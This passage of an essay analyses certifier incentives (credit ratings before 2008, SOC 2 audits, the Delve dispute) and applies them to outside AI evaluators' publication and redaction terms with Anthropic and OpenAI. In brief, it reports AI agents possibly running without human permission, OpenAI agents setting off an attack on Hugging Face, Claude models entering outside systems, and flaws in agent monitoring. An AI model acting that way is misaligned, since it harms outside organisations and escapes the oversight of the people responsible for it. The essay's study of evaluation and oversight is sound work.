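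The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look. Many investors' internal rules and loan contracts referred to Moody's and Standard & Poor's by name, so companies might have kept buying ratings from Moody's even if investors had lost faith in all of them.

An agency could also wait until it has learned to rate the product properly, and earn more later from a better reputation. Hunt gives several reasons why this might not pay. Some products cannot be sold without a rating, so there may be no market to enter later. The agency may be able to learn only by rating. A capable rival may take the market first, and more competition makes this more likely. Income is also worth less the later it arrives. At a cost of capital of 11% to 12%, which Hunt considers reasonable for Moody's, about the first seven years of a permanent income are worth as much today as all later years combined. If bad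 ratings take that long to be discovered, an agency may do better by selling them at once.

Hunt's argument assumes that the agency knows its ratings are poor, and he concedes that evidence from inside the agencies is limited. He would make an agency hand over its profits from rating a new product if the ratings turn out badly, unless it warned at the outset that they were of low quality.

AI evaluators constantly meet new products, since each generation of models may have abilities that earlier tests did not cover. Hunt's argument only partly applies to them. They have no century-old corporate bond business to fall back on, so a serious failure could damage everything they do. But readers might excuse the failure because nobody had tested such a model before.

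### When concern for reputation makes reports worse

In Hunt's model, the agency has too little reputation at stake. Economists have also described certifiers that give worse opinions because they care about reputation. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) models a rating agency that takes no bribes, has no conflict of interest, and wants only to look competent.

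The agency has to rate a project as good or bad, and public information already gives some indication of which it is. An able agency's private research always reveals the truth, while a less able agency's research is no better than a coin toss. Each agency knows whether it is able, but investors don't.

An able agency reports what it finds, while a less able one tries to give the rating that an able one would probably have given. If the public information strongly favours the project, the less able agency gives it a good rating even when its own research is unfavourable, because investors who see the agency make a mistake will know that it isn't able.

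In this version the agency's research is worthless, so ignoring it does no harm. Mariano maintains that the main results also hold under more general assumptions, in which case an agency that conforms may withhold useful information. Suppose public information gives a project a 90% chance of being good, but an agency whose research is right 70% of the time finds a problem. Combining the two lowers the chance to 79%. If the agency goes along with public opinion, investors continue to believe the chance is 90%.

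Agencies can also be too harsh. A bad rating makes borrowing more expensive, which may cause a good project to fail, and the failure will seem to prove the agency right. Mariano finds that a less able monopoly agency with a high reputation may therefore give a bad rating even when public information mildly favours the project and the agency's own research agrees. If a bad rating always makes the project fail, this can happen once investors think the probability that the agency is able exceeds two-thirds. In an article for VoxEU, Mariano adds that mistakes are easier to notice after a good rating, because more investors and analysts follow the company.

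Competition changes the mistakes rating agencies make but does not remove them. An agency that newcomers could replace has to stand out, so a less able one contradicts public opinion more often than a monopolist would. It may also give too many good ratings, because a client with a bad rating might ask a newcomer for a second opinion, which would give the newcomer a chance to build a reputation.

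Mariano's model does not show how common any of this is, but she quotes a case in which concern for reputation led to concealment. SEC staff reported in 2008 that a committee at one rating agency knew a faulty model had produced the ratings of almost a dozen securities. The committee left the ratings in place for several months, until the agency downgraded the securities for other reasons. According to the agency, committee members had considered its reputational interest in keeping the error private. Outsiders could not see the rating model and learned of the error only because the SEC had examined the agency.

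In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Ely and Välimäki use the example of a car mechanic to describe how a certifier's concern for reputation can destroy its business. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine, while an honest one wants to replace only those that need it. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic did, but not what the cars needed, so replacing an engine makes an honest mechanic look more like a dishonest one. The honest mechanic is therefore tempted to do a cheap tune-up even when a car needs a new engine, and customers who foresee this stay away.

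The honest mechanic would do the right repair if there were no later customers to impress. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when customers, too, have a long-term interest in the relationship. The equivalent danger is that a certifier may refuse issuers the approvals they deserve, to avoid looking as if it sells approvals.

### Exposure by leaks and repeat tests

Relying parties can sometimes learn that an opinion is wrong before anything fails. An employee may leak a document, customers may compare what they know, a rival may examine the same product, or a second team may repeat the test. Each of these can raise *q* while most of the evidence stays private.

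Small chances of a leak add up. Suppose each person who knows that an opinion is false has a 2% chance of ever revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 18% with ten such people and 64% with 50. A certifier with five equal clients will refuse to lie only if *q*, the chance of exposure, is at least 20%, so it would be safe to trust once a false opinion required the silence of 12 people. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues influence one another and the people who know may all have the same reason to keep quiet.

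Leaks are much better at exposing lies than at exposing incompetence, because if a certifier honestly overlooked a danger, its staff have no secret to reveal.

A 2026 dispute over the start-up Delve shows how an accusation can arise without any visible failure. It concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on how well a company protects the data it holds. Business customers often demand such a report before buying. Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that a licensed accounting firm has to do the examination. Delve sold software that was supposed to automate much of the compliance work.

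DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), an anonymous Substack article, accused the start-up Delve of faking its clients' compliance. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the accusations included generating fake reports and using auditors that claimed to be American but were fronts for foreign certification mills. The Tech describes the author as a former client, while Corporate Compliance Insights describes a group of former customers who compared notes and used a leaked internal spreadsheet. The group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

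Delve denies the accusations. According to Inc., it says that many compliance companies give clients a standard set of controls to adapt, so some overlap between reports is normal. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blames a malicious attacker who, he says, bought the service under false pretences, took internal data and misrepresented it. He also admitted that Delve "grew too fast" and offered every customer a free new audit. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

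Shared templates could explain why the reports describe controls in the same words. They would be a poor explanation for another allegation Oliver discusses, that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had finished the work. Only the files of Delve and its auditors could settle whether that happened.

Whether or not they were right, the accusers did not have to wait for a certified company to be hacked. The similarity between reports was obvious to anyone who could compare hundreds of them, though no single report would have looked odd. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking whether findings make sense, since "zero incidents" at dozens or hundreds of organisations should arouse suspicion. A customer who holds one confidential report cannot make that comparison unless other customers share theirs. The article also warns that purchasing teams may care more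 about getting a certificate quickly than about how rigorous it is. If so, few of them will look for a pattern.

The affair also shows that a leak can be hard for outsiders to judge. The accuser was anonymous and relied on documents that Delve said were stolen and taken out of context. Outsiders had some way to check, since any company that had received reports through Delve could compare its own copies. Strictly speaking, the certifiers were the audit firms that signed the reports. If those firms were fronts, as the accusers allege, they had little reputation to lose.

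Repeat checks can produce evidence much faster than waiting for failures, because an inspector who opens a certifier's files looks for bad work, which is far more common than a visible disaster. If a careful certifier does poor work in 10% of its files and a lax one in 30%, 12 clean files in a random sample are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the careful one, as in the first row of the table above. Some certifiers do far worse. Oliver recalls that the American audit regulator found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits by BF Borgers that it inspected. The SEC later charged the firm with fabricating audit documentation, in a case that covered more than 1,500 filings.

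A second certifier could do the same by repeating some of the first one's tests under the same duty of confidentiality and publishing only whether it agreed. Suppose *q* is 10%, but the certifier needs 20% because it has five equal clients. If a repeat test catches a false opinion 90% of the time, repeating about one in eight of the certifier's examinations, chosen at random, would be enough. But the second certifier must not depend on the same clients, and it will catch honest mistakes only if its methods differ from the first one's.

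## What a published opinion tells the reader when its subject can redact or block it

Readers learn only what a certifier publishes. The certifier chooses how precise its opinions will be and whether to report failures, but the issuer may also be able to cut passages from a report or block its publication.

### How much a certifier chooses to say

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) observes that most scientific journals only accept or reject a paper, while the companies that run entrance exams report an exact grade. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that a monopoly certifier that knows the exact quality can do best by revealing only whether it clears some minimum, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

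Suppose some items on a market are so harmful that nobody will buy anything without a certificate. Each harmless item's quality equals its value to a buyer, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the certifier reports exact quality, its most profitable fee is 0.5. Only producers whose items are worth more than 0.5 will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of 0.25 per harmless item.

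If the certifier instead says only that an item is harmless, every certified item sells for the average, 0.5. Producers of harmless items will pay up to 0.5 for the certificate, because they could sell nothing without it. The certifier earns twice as much as before by telling buyers less. A producer whose item is worth 0.95 gets no more for it than one whose item is worth 0.05, but has no other certifier to go to.

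Lizzeri also found that competition can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a rival reports exact quality for a fee of 0.1, and the first certifier cuts its fee to almost nothing. Producers with items worth more than 0.6 gain by switching to the rival. The remaining items are worth only 0.3 on average, so producers with items worth more than 0.4 switch too, which lowers the average again. Switching stops when only items worth less than 0.2 still have the vague certificate. If the rival's fee also falls towards zero, almost every producer gets an exact grade.

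This complicates Strausz's argument for concentration. A certifier with the whole market has the most to lose by lying, but it is also free to say very little.

A minimum standard is useful only if readers know what the minimum is. Cotra points out that AI developers do not generally make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. When an AI evaluator agrees that a risk is low, readers may not know how low it had to be for the evaluator to agree.

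*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) gives a better reason for vagueness, showing that a certifier can make bribes less tempting by publishing less. In the model, each producer decides how much to invest in quality, and more investment makes a good item more likely. As in Strausz's model, buyers discover any lie by using the item and then abandon the certifier. Without a certifier, no producer could prove that its item was good, so none would invest.

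Suppose a good item is worth 1, a bad one is worth nothing, and a producer pays *e*²/2 to make a good one with probability *e*. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Pollrich and Wagner's. An honest certifier that reports exact quality earns the most by charging a fee of 0.5. Half of all items are then good, and the certifier earns 0.25 per period on average. The producer of a bad item would pay up to 1 for a false certificate. The certifier is honest only if its future profit is worth at least 1 today, which requires δ, the value today of one unit of income next period, to be at least 0.8.

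Now the certifier announces a less precise system. Good items get a top certificate two-thirds of the time. The remaining good items and all the bad ones get an ordinary certificate. One in four items with an ordinary certificate is good, so buyers pay 0.25 for them. At a fee of 0.25, every producer buys a certificate, half of all items are still good, and the certifier still earns 0.25 per period. The producer of a bad item would again pay 1 for a false top certificate, but it would have paid the certifier 0.25 anyway, so the bribe brings in only 0.75 more. The certifier now needs a δ of only 0.75 for buyers to trust it. With a δ of 0.78, it could be trusted to issue these vague certificates but not exact ones.

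Pollrich and Wagner conclude that banning vague certificates could destroy a market in which certifiers earn little from their reputations. More patient certifiers can report exactly without losing credibility.

Their argument assumes that buyers discover every lie. In the example, anyone who uses a bad item with a top certificate finds out immediately that the certifier lied. But a vague, false opinion about a rare danger may never be exposed. If vague wording cuts the certifier's gain from lying by a quarter but halves the chance of being caught, the certifier is more tempted to lie than before.

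### When failed applications stay secret

Certifiers also have to decide whether to reveal that someone applied and failed. According to Farhi and colleagues, journals, lenders and organic-food certifiers usually don't disclose rejections, whereas exam companies disclose a student's earlier attempts. Rating agencies have often withheld unfavourable results too. If a borrower appealed against a proposed rating and lost, the agency might leave the rating unpublished and collect a "break-up fee". This secrecy allows rating shopping, in which an issuer seeks several opinions and publishes only the most favourable.

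Farhi and colleagues argue that the secrecy arises because sellers usually choose the certifier. Sellers dislike having their failures published, so a certifier that publishes them attracts less business. In their model, a seller can first try a demanding certifier that approves only high-quality products and, if rejected, go to an easier one that approves anything acceptable.

Suppose half of all acceptable products are of high quality. Of 100 sellers, 50 go straight to the easier certifier, and 25 of these have high-quality products. The other 50 try the demanding certifier first. It approves 25 and secretly rejects 25, who then get the easier certificate. Of the 75 products with that certificate, only a third are of high quality. The secret rejections therefore hurt sellers who never tried the demanding certifier, because buyers can't tell them apart from those it rejected.

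Rumours help buyers. If they hear about half of the rejections, they can set those products aside, and 40% of the remaining products with the easier certificate are of high quality.

### What silence means when a developer can block a review

A developer that can block an AI evaluator's report is much like a seller whose rejection stays secret. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 80 are sound. An accurate certifier reviews 50 of the 100, chosen at random, and finds 40 sound and ten unsound. It publishes the 40 approvals, but the developers block the ten adverse reviews.

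Every published approval is correct. The other 60 systems all look unreviewed, but ten of them had reviews that were blocked. The remaining 50 had no review, and 40 of those are sound. A system that looks unreviewed therefore has a 40 in 60 chance of being sound, or 0.67. A reader who did not know about the blocking would put the chance at 0.8.

If a fraction *s* of all systems is sound and the certifier reviews a fraction *r* of them, the chance that an apparently unreviewed system is sound is

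*s*(1−*r*) / (1−*sr*)

With *s* at 0.8, the result depends on how common reviews are.

| Share of systems reviewed | Chance that an apparently unreviewed system is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.29 |

Blocking also damages the certifier's reputation. The public sees 40 approvals and no refusals, and a certifier that approved everything would have the same record. An honest certifier's refusals are its best evidence of independence, but readers never see them. Until some of the approved systems fail, readers have little evidence to tell the two certifiers apart.

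If the certifier can announce each review when it begins, readers can separate the ten systems whose announced reviews never appeared from the 50 that had no review. All ten are unsound, while 80% of the 50 are sound. A developer then gains little by blocking an adverse review, because readers can guess what it said.

In practice, a missing review is harder to interpret. Suppose one in five favourable reviews also fails to appear, perhaps because the evaluator runs short of staff or cannot agree with the developer on what is confidential. Eight sound systems then lack a published review, along with the ten unsound ones, so a system whose announced review is missing has a 44% chance of being sound. Readers also need to know when to expect the report, since a one-month wait means little if reviews usually take three months. A developer that fears the result can still decline to invite an evaluator.

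A veto may also change what the certifier writes. If the certifier expects the developer to block a harsh report, it may decide that a mild one is better than none. Suppose it softens five of the ten adverse reviews into approvals with reservations, and the developers let these through. Five of the 45 published approvals are then for unsound systems, so only 89% of approvals are right. Softening therefore gives readers less reason to believe the approvals, whereas the veto alone affected only what they could infer from silence.

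Announcing the review could make the certifier more or less likely to soften its opinion. The developer can no longer hide a bad result by blocking the report, so it has more reason to argue over the wording. But the certifier can resist more easily, because the developer will look bad if no report appears. The outcome probably depends on how much the certifier needs the developer's goodwill.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

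METR has published its terms with developers in unusual detail. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it assessed Anthropic's redactions by describing their general scope, saying whether it agreed with the stated reasons, weighing Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency, and saying whether any redacted passage mattered to its disagreements with the report. METR concluded that disclosing the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

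In October 2025, METR had applied the same criteria to the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found them justified on balance. With such a judgement, readers who trust METR need not wonder whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusion. But METR's judgements do not cover everything it saw. In March 2026, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it had given METR in private correspondence.

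Under its nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the March review, and it could veto publication because the process was still a pilot. But it allowed METR to disclose any redactions and to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training and scale had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

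The same terms applied two months later to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 staff members judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

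METR worried that following up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk could have biased the results. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did everything else.

The private information Anthropic provided lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to agree with the conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Readers can consider both points without seeing Anthropic's private information,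 so they don't have to rely on METR's word as much as its private access might suggest.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one of the document it first received and one that allowed for Anthropic's later corrections. In March, the second version dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. In May, METR objected in the first version that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, then removed the objection from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the error. METR recommends reading the first versions, which show what Anthropic had to fix. The two versions do not show whether METR softened its criticism before it finished the first.

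Anthropic let both reviews appear, and in May it redacted nothing, even though METR openly criticized its evidence. That is some reason to doubt that the veto suppressed much. But both reviews agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, as did the one in October 2025, and a developer has least reason to block a review that agrees with it. They are poor evidence of what Anthropic would have done if METR had found the risk unacceptable. METR's right to announce its reviews guarded against Anthropic blocking one unnoticed, provided METR announced them early enough for people to notice a missing report.

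### No veto, but a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, had different terms. It assessed the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what non-public information could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information.

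However, a company could leave the project before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any other developer joined and then left. The 60 apparently unreviewed systems present the same difficulty.

Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. It admitted that it had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims without mentioning the removals in the report.

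METR accepts no payment for this work but depends on good relations with developers. It said this affected the report, though it stood by its conclusions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author might drop such a claim anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how much tact contributed to these omissions.

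A certifier can soften a report for public-spirited reasons. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on how OpenAI's agents had set off an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The groups said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls.

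An evaluator might reasonably decide to soften a report now to get more access later. But readers cannot correct for this unless they know how much the report was softened.

### How the terms changed in late 2026

Terms did not become steadily more open after May. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. So readers of the summary could not rely on METR to tell them whether OpenAI had cut anything.

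In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But The Indian Express reports that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

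Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Under the new terms, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was cut. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes these terms as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

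SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it keeps the right of approval while new evaluators learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. Anthropic therefore has the most control over the evaluators whose work on its models has left readers the least public record to judge. Anthropic has announced SecureBio's review, so people would at least notice if it never appeared. They could also notice if METR's investigation into incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems never appeared, because Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned it while it was under way.

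METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic was heavily redacted, which shows how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Although the new terms make it harder to suppress unwelcome conclusions, readers still cannot check a conclusion that favors the developer when the evidence for it is redacted.

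OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they got less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's terms, which he quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

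Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI a way to keep an awkward remark out of a report without redacting anything. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, though readers would not learn what the employee said.

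## Issuer-pays and the credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

An issuer that can block a certifier's opinion has some power over the certifier even if it pays nothing. Companies and banks that issue bonds have much more, because they choose the rating agency, pay it, decide whether to publish its rating, and can take their next bond to a rival.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. John Moody began rating American railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings in a book. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, date the switch to issuer-pays to the early 1970s. They attribute it partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors share a rating book without paying for it.

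The fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond is typically 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. Part of an agency's income can depend on the rating it reaches. Jeon and Lovo quote congressional testimony by the law professor John Coffee, who said the client first pays for advice, an explanation of the agency's model and an indication of the likely rating. The client pays a second fee only if it decides to go ahead. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add that agencies sell related consulting services and may renegotiate their list prices with regular customers.

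An agency can therefore lose money by giving an unwelcome rating, even if nobody offers it a bribe. The public does not see the ratings that clients turned down. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, admitted that the market doesn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

### A product the client can redesign

Before 2008, banks bought home loans by the thousand, pooled them and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided these claims, called mortgage-backed securities, into tranches. If borrowers defaulted, holders of the lowest tranche took the first losses, and holders of the top tranche lost money only after the lower tranches had lost everything. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applied the same method to a pool of other debts, often the lower tranches of mortgage-backed securities.

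Suppose two mortgage bonds each have a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells a senior claim that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, and the senior claim is no safer than either bond. The senior claim's rating therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about how correlated the defaults are, which nobody can observe directly.

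With favourable assumptions, this method could turn risky debts into large amounts of AAA-rated securities. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

The arranger of a structured deal, usually an investment bank, can get a better rating by changing the loans or the sizes of the tranches, while a company has to improve its business or its finances. According to CFO's account of a 2008 report by SEC staff, arrangers had this flexibility and also had substantial influence over which agencies rated their deals.

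The staff reviewed a sample of 642 deals and found, as cited by Bolton and colleagues, that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). For CDOs of subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92% of the deals.

The 12 arrangers averaged less than 7% of the subprime mortgage business each. By the earlier condition *s* ≤ *q*, an agency could justify refusing an arranger of that size if it expected a 7% chance of exposure. But an agency cannot easily tighten its model for one arranger. Stricter criteria would apply to all of them, and all of them could go to a rival, so the agency risked losing more than one arranger's share.

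The relevant client share for a decision about criteria is therefore the whole product line. For Moody's in 2006, that was structured finance, which brought in 54% of its rating revenue. If stricter criteria would have cost Moody's all of that revenue, strictness would have paid only if the chance of being exposed for lax criteria was at least 54%, even if exposure would have destroyed the firm. If exposure would have cost it only the structured finance business, strictness would have paid only if exposure was certain. Both thresholds are upper limits, because arrangers could not have dropped Moody's entirely while investors still wanted its ratings.

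### Building up trust and spending it

The agencies argued in their defence that lax ratings would be too dangerous for them because their reputation was at stake. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a formal model in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only when a large enough fraction of an agency's income comes from sources other than complex products.

In the model, investors do not know whether an agency is committed to the truth or will give whatever rating earns it the most money. An issuer can sell its product only with a high rating, so an agency that refuses to give one earns no fee. The fee for a high rating rises as investors become more confident that the agency is honest.

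In an illustrative example, investors fully trust an agency that reviews one complex product per period, and half of these products are sound. The agency earns 10 for a high rating and nothing for a refusal, so honest work brings in an average of 5 per period. It values next period's income at 80% of this period's, so its future income from honest work is worth 20 today. If it gives a bad product a high rating, there is a 30% chance that it is exposed and earns nothing afterward. The false rating earns 10 now against an expected loss of 6 in future income, so the agency gives the high rating.

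Suppose the agency also earns 4 per period from rating ordinary corporate bonds, and would lose that income too if it were exposed. Its future income is then worth 36, and 30% of that is 10.8, so honesty is more profitable. In this example, ordinary business has to supply at least 40% of the agency's honest income for honesty to be worthwhile.

A newcomer with no other income can behave better than an established agency. If investors only half trust it, it might earn 5 instead of 10 for a high rating. Lying would then gain it 5 but carry an expected loss of 6, provided that honesty would soon win it full trust. It therefore refuses to give a bad product a high rating, and investors trust it more. As its fee rises towards 10, the gain from lying exceeds the expected loss, and the agency begins to give bad products high ratings. Mathis and colleagues find that when complex products are a major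 source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation is certain to inflate its ratings.

A long, clean record does not show that a rating agency will stay honest, because an agency that is honest only while its reputation is worth building has the same record as one that is honest on principle.

Mathis and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over the eight years they studied. This is some evidence of falling standards, but sincere and growing optimism about house prices would have had the same effect.

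The model also assumes that an agency's ordinary ratings business suffers when its complex ratings fail. If Hunt was right to doubt this, having a large corporate bond business did little to discipline the agencies.

Klein and Leffler argued that prices above cost give sellers a reason to stay honest, and the rating agencies charged such prices. Bolton and colleagues cite press reports that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 and that its operating margin exceeded 50% for six consecutive years. But much of this income came from rating the products on which Moody's had an incentive to be lax, and high profits protect readers only if the certifier would keep them by being strict.

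### Investors who take ratings at face value

Bolton and colleagues ask how inflated ratings can sell when buyers know that issuers pay for them. They divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the conflict of interest, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Such trust can be reasonable, since a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on the investments' performance has little reason to spend weeks studying a CDO.

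The agency in their model announces its fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only for a good one.

Suppose an issuer without a rating can sell one unit to every investor at a profit of 11 per unit. Investors who trust a good rating will buy two units each, at a profit of 8 per unit. If the agency rates everything as good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and will not pay the higher price, so the issuer can sell only to trusting ones. If 90% of investors are trusting, the issuer makes 14.4 per investor in the market and will pay up to 3.4 per investor for the rating. If 60% are trusting, it makes 9.6 per investor, less than the 11 it would make without a rating.

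The agency weighs this fee against the future profits it could lose. Suppose its research is right 95% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. Investments it privately considers bad then default 19% of the time. If investors ignore its ratings after such a default, the agency will take the fee of 3.4 unless its future profits are worth more than about 18. If a boom halves the chance of default and leaves the fee unchanged, those profits must be worth more than about 36 to deter it.

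Ratings inflation is more likely in good times, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer failures expose bad ones. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, reach a similar result in a model that also includes competition for analysts. They find that ratings are less accurate in booms, especially when booms tend not to last, because an agency that expects leaner years has less future income to protect.

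In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an agency is also more inclined to inflate the ratings of issuers that return often or bring large deals. They cite evidence from He, Qian and Strahan that large issuers of structured products received more favourable ratings. They also cite a study by Faltin-Traeger, which found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had rated an early deal favourably.

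Some assumptions in Bolton and colleagues' model make reputation look more effective at keeping rating agencies honest than it is. For example, the model assumes that after a default, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme.

Other assumptions bias the model against the industry. Every investor in it is risk-neutral, so issuers have no reason to divide securities into tranches except to deceive trusting investors. In reality, some investors want a safe claim and others will accept more risk for a higher return, so tranches also have an honest use.

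### Shopping with honest certifiers

Issuers can obtain inflated ratings even if no agency inflates its ratings. In *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that every agency produces an unbiased estimate. The published ratings are still biased because the issuer sees several estimates and publishes the best one.

Suppose half of all systems are bad and half are sound. Each certifier approves 20% of bad systems and rejects 20% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a bad system goes to two certifiers, the chance that both reject it is 80% × 80% = 64%. It therefore has a 36% chance of getting at least one approval, which its developer can publish.

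| Certifiers consulted | Chance that a bad system gets an approval | Chance that a sound system gets an approval | Share of systems with an approval that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 40% |

An approval has become much weaker evidence, even though no certifier has become less accurate. The harm comes from not knowing how many certifiers the developer consulted, because a reader who knows the number can correct for it. If the developer consulted two and only one approval appears, the other certifier must have rejected the system. Sound and bad systems are equally likely to get one approval and one rejection, so the reader is back to even odds. If both certifiers approved the system, the chance that it is bad is only about 6%.

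Skreta and Veldkamp use this mechanism to explain why ratings failed so badly in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little from choosing among the ratings and publishes them all to reassure investors. Agencies disagree more about complex products. If each agency's estimate is typically off by one notch (one step on the rating scale), the highest of three ratings is about 0.85 notches too high on average. If estimates are typically off by two notches, it is about 1.7 notches too high.

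Skreta and Veldkamp cite figures showing that sales of structured CDOs, a complex form of debt, grew from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. They also note that complex CDOs defaulted much more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings.

Shopping probably explains only part of the failure. Jeon and Lovo describe a study in which Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later than tranches with several, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. But more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, and with only three major agencies, most of these issuers could have hidden few, if any, other ratings.

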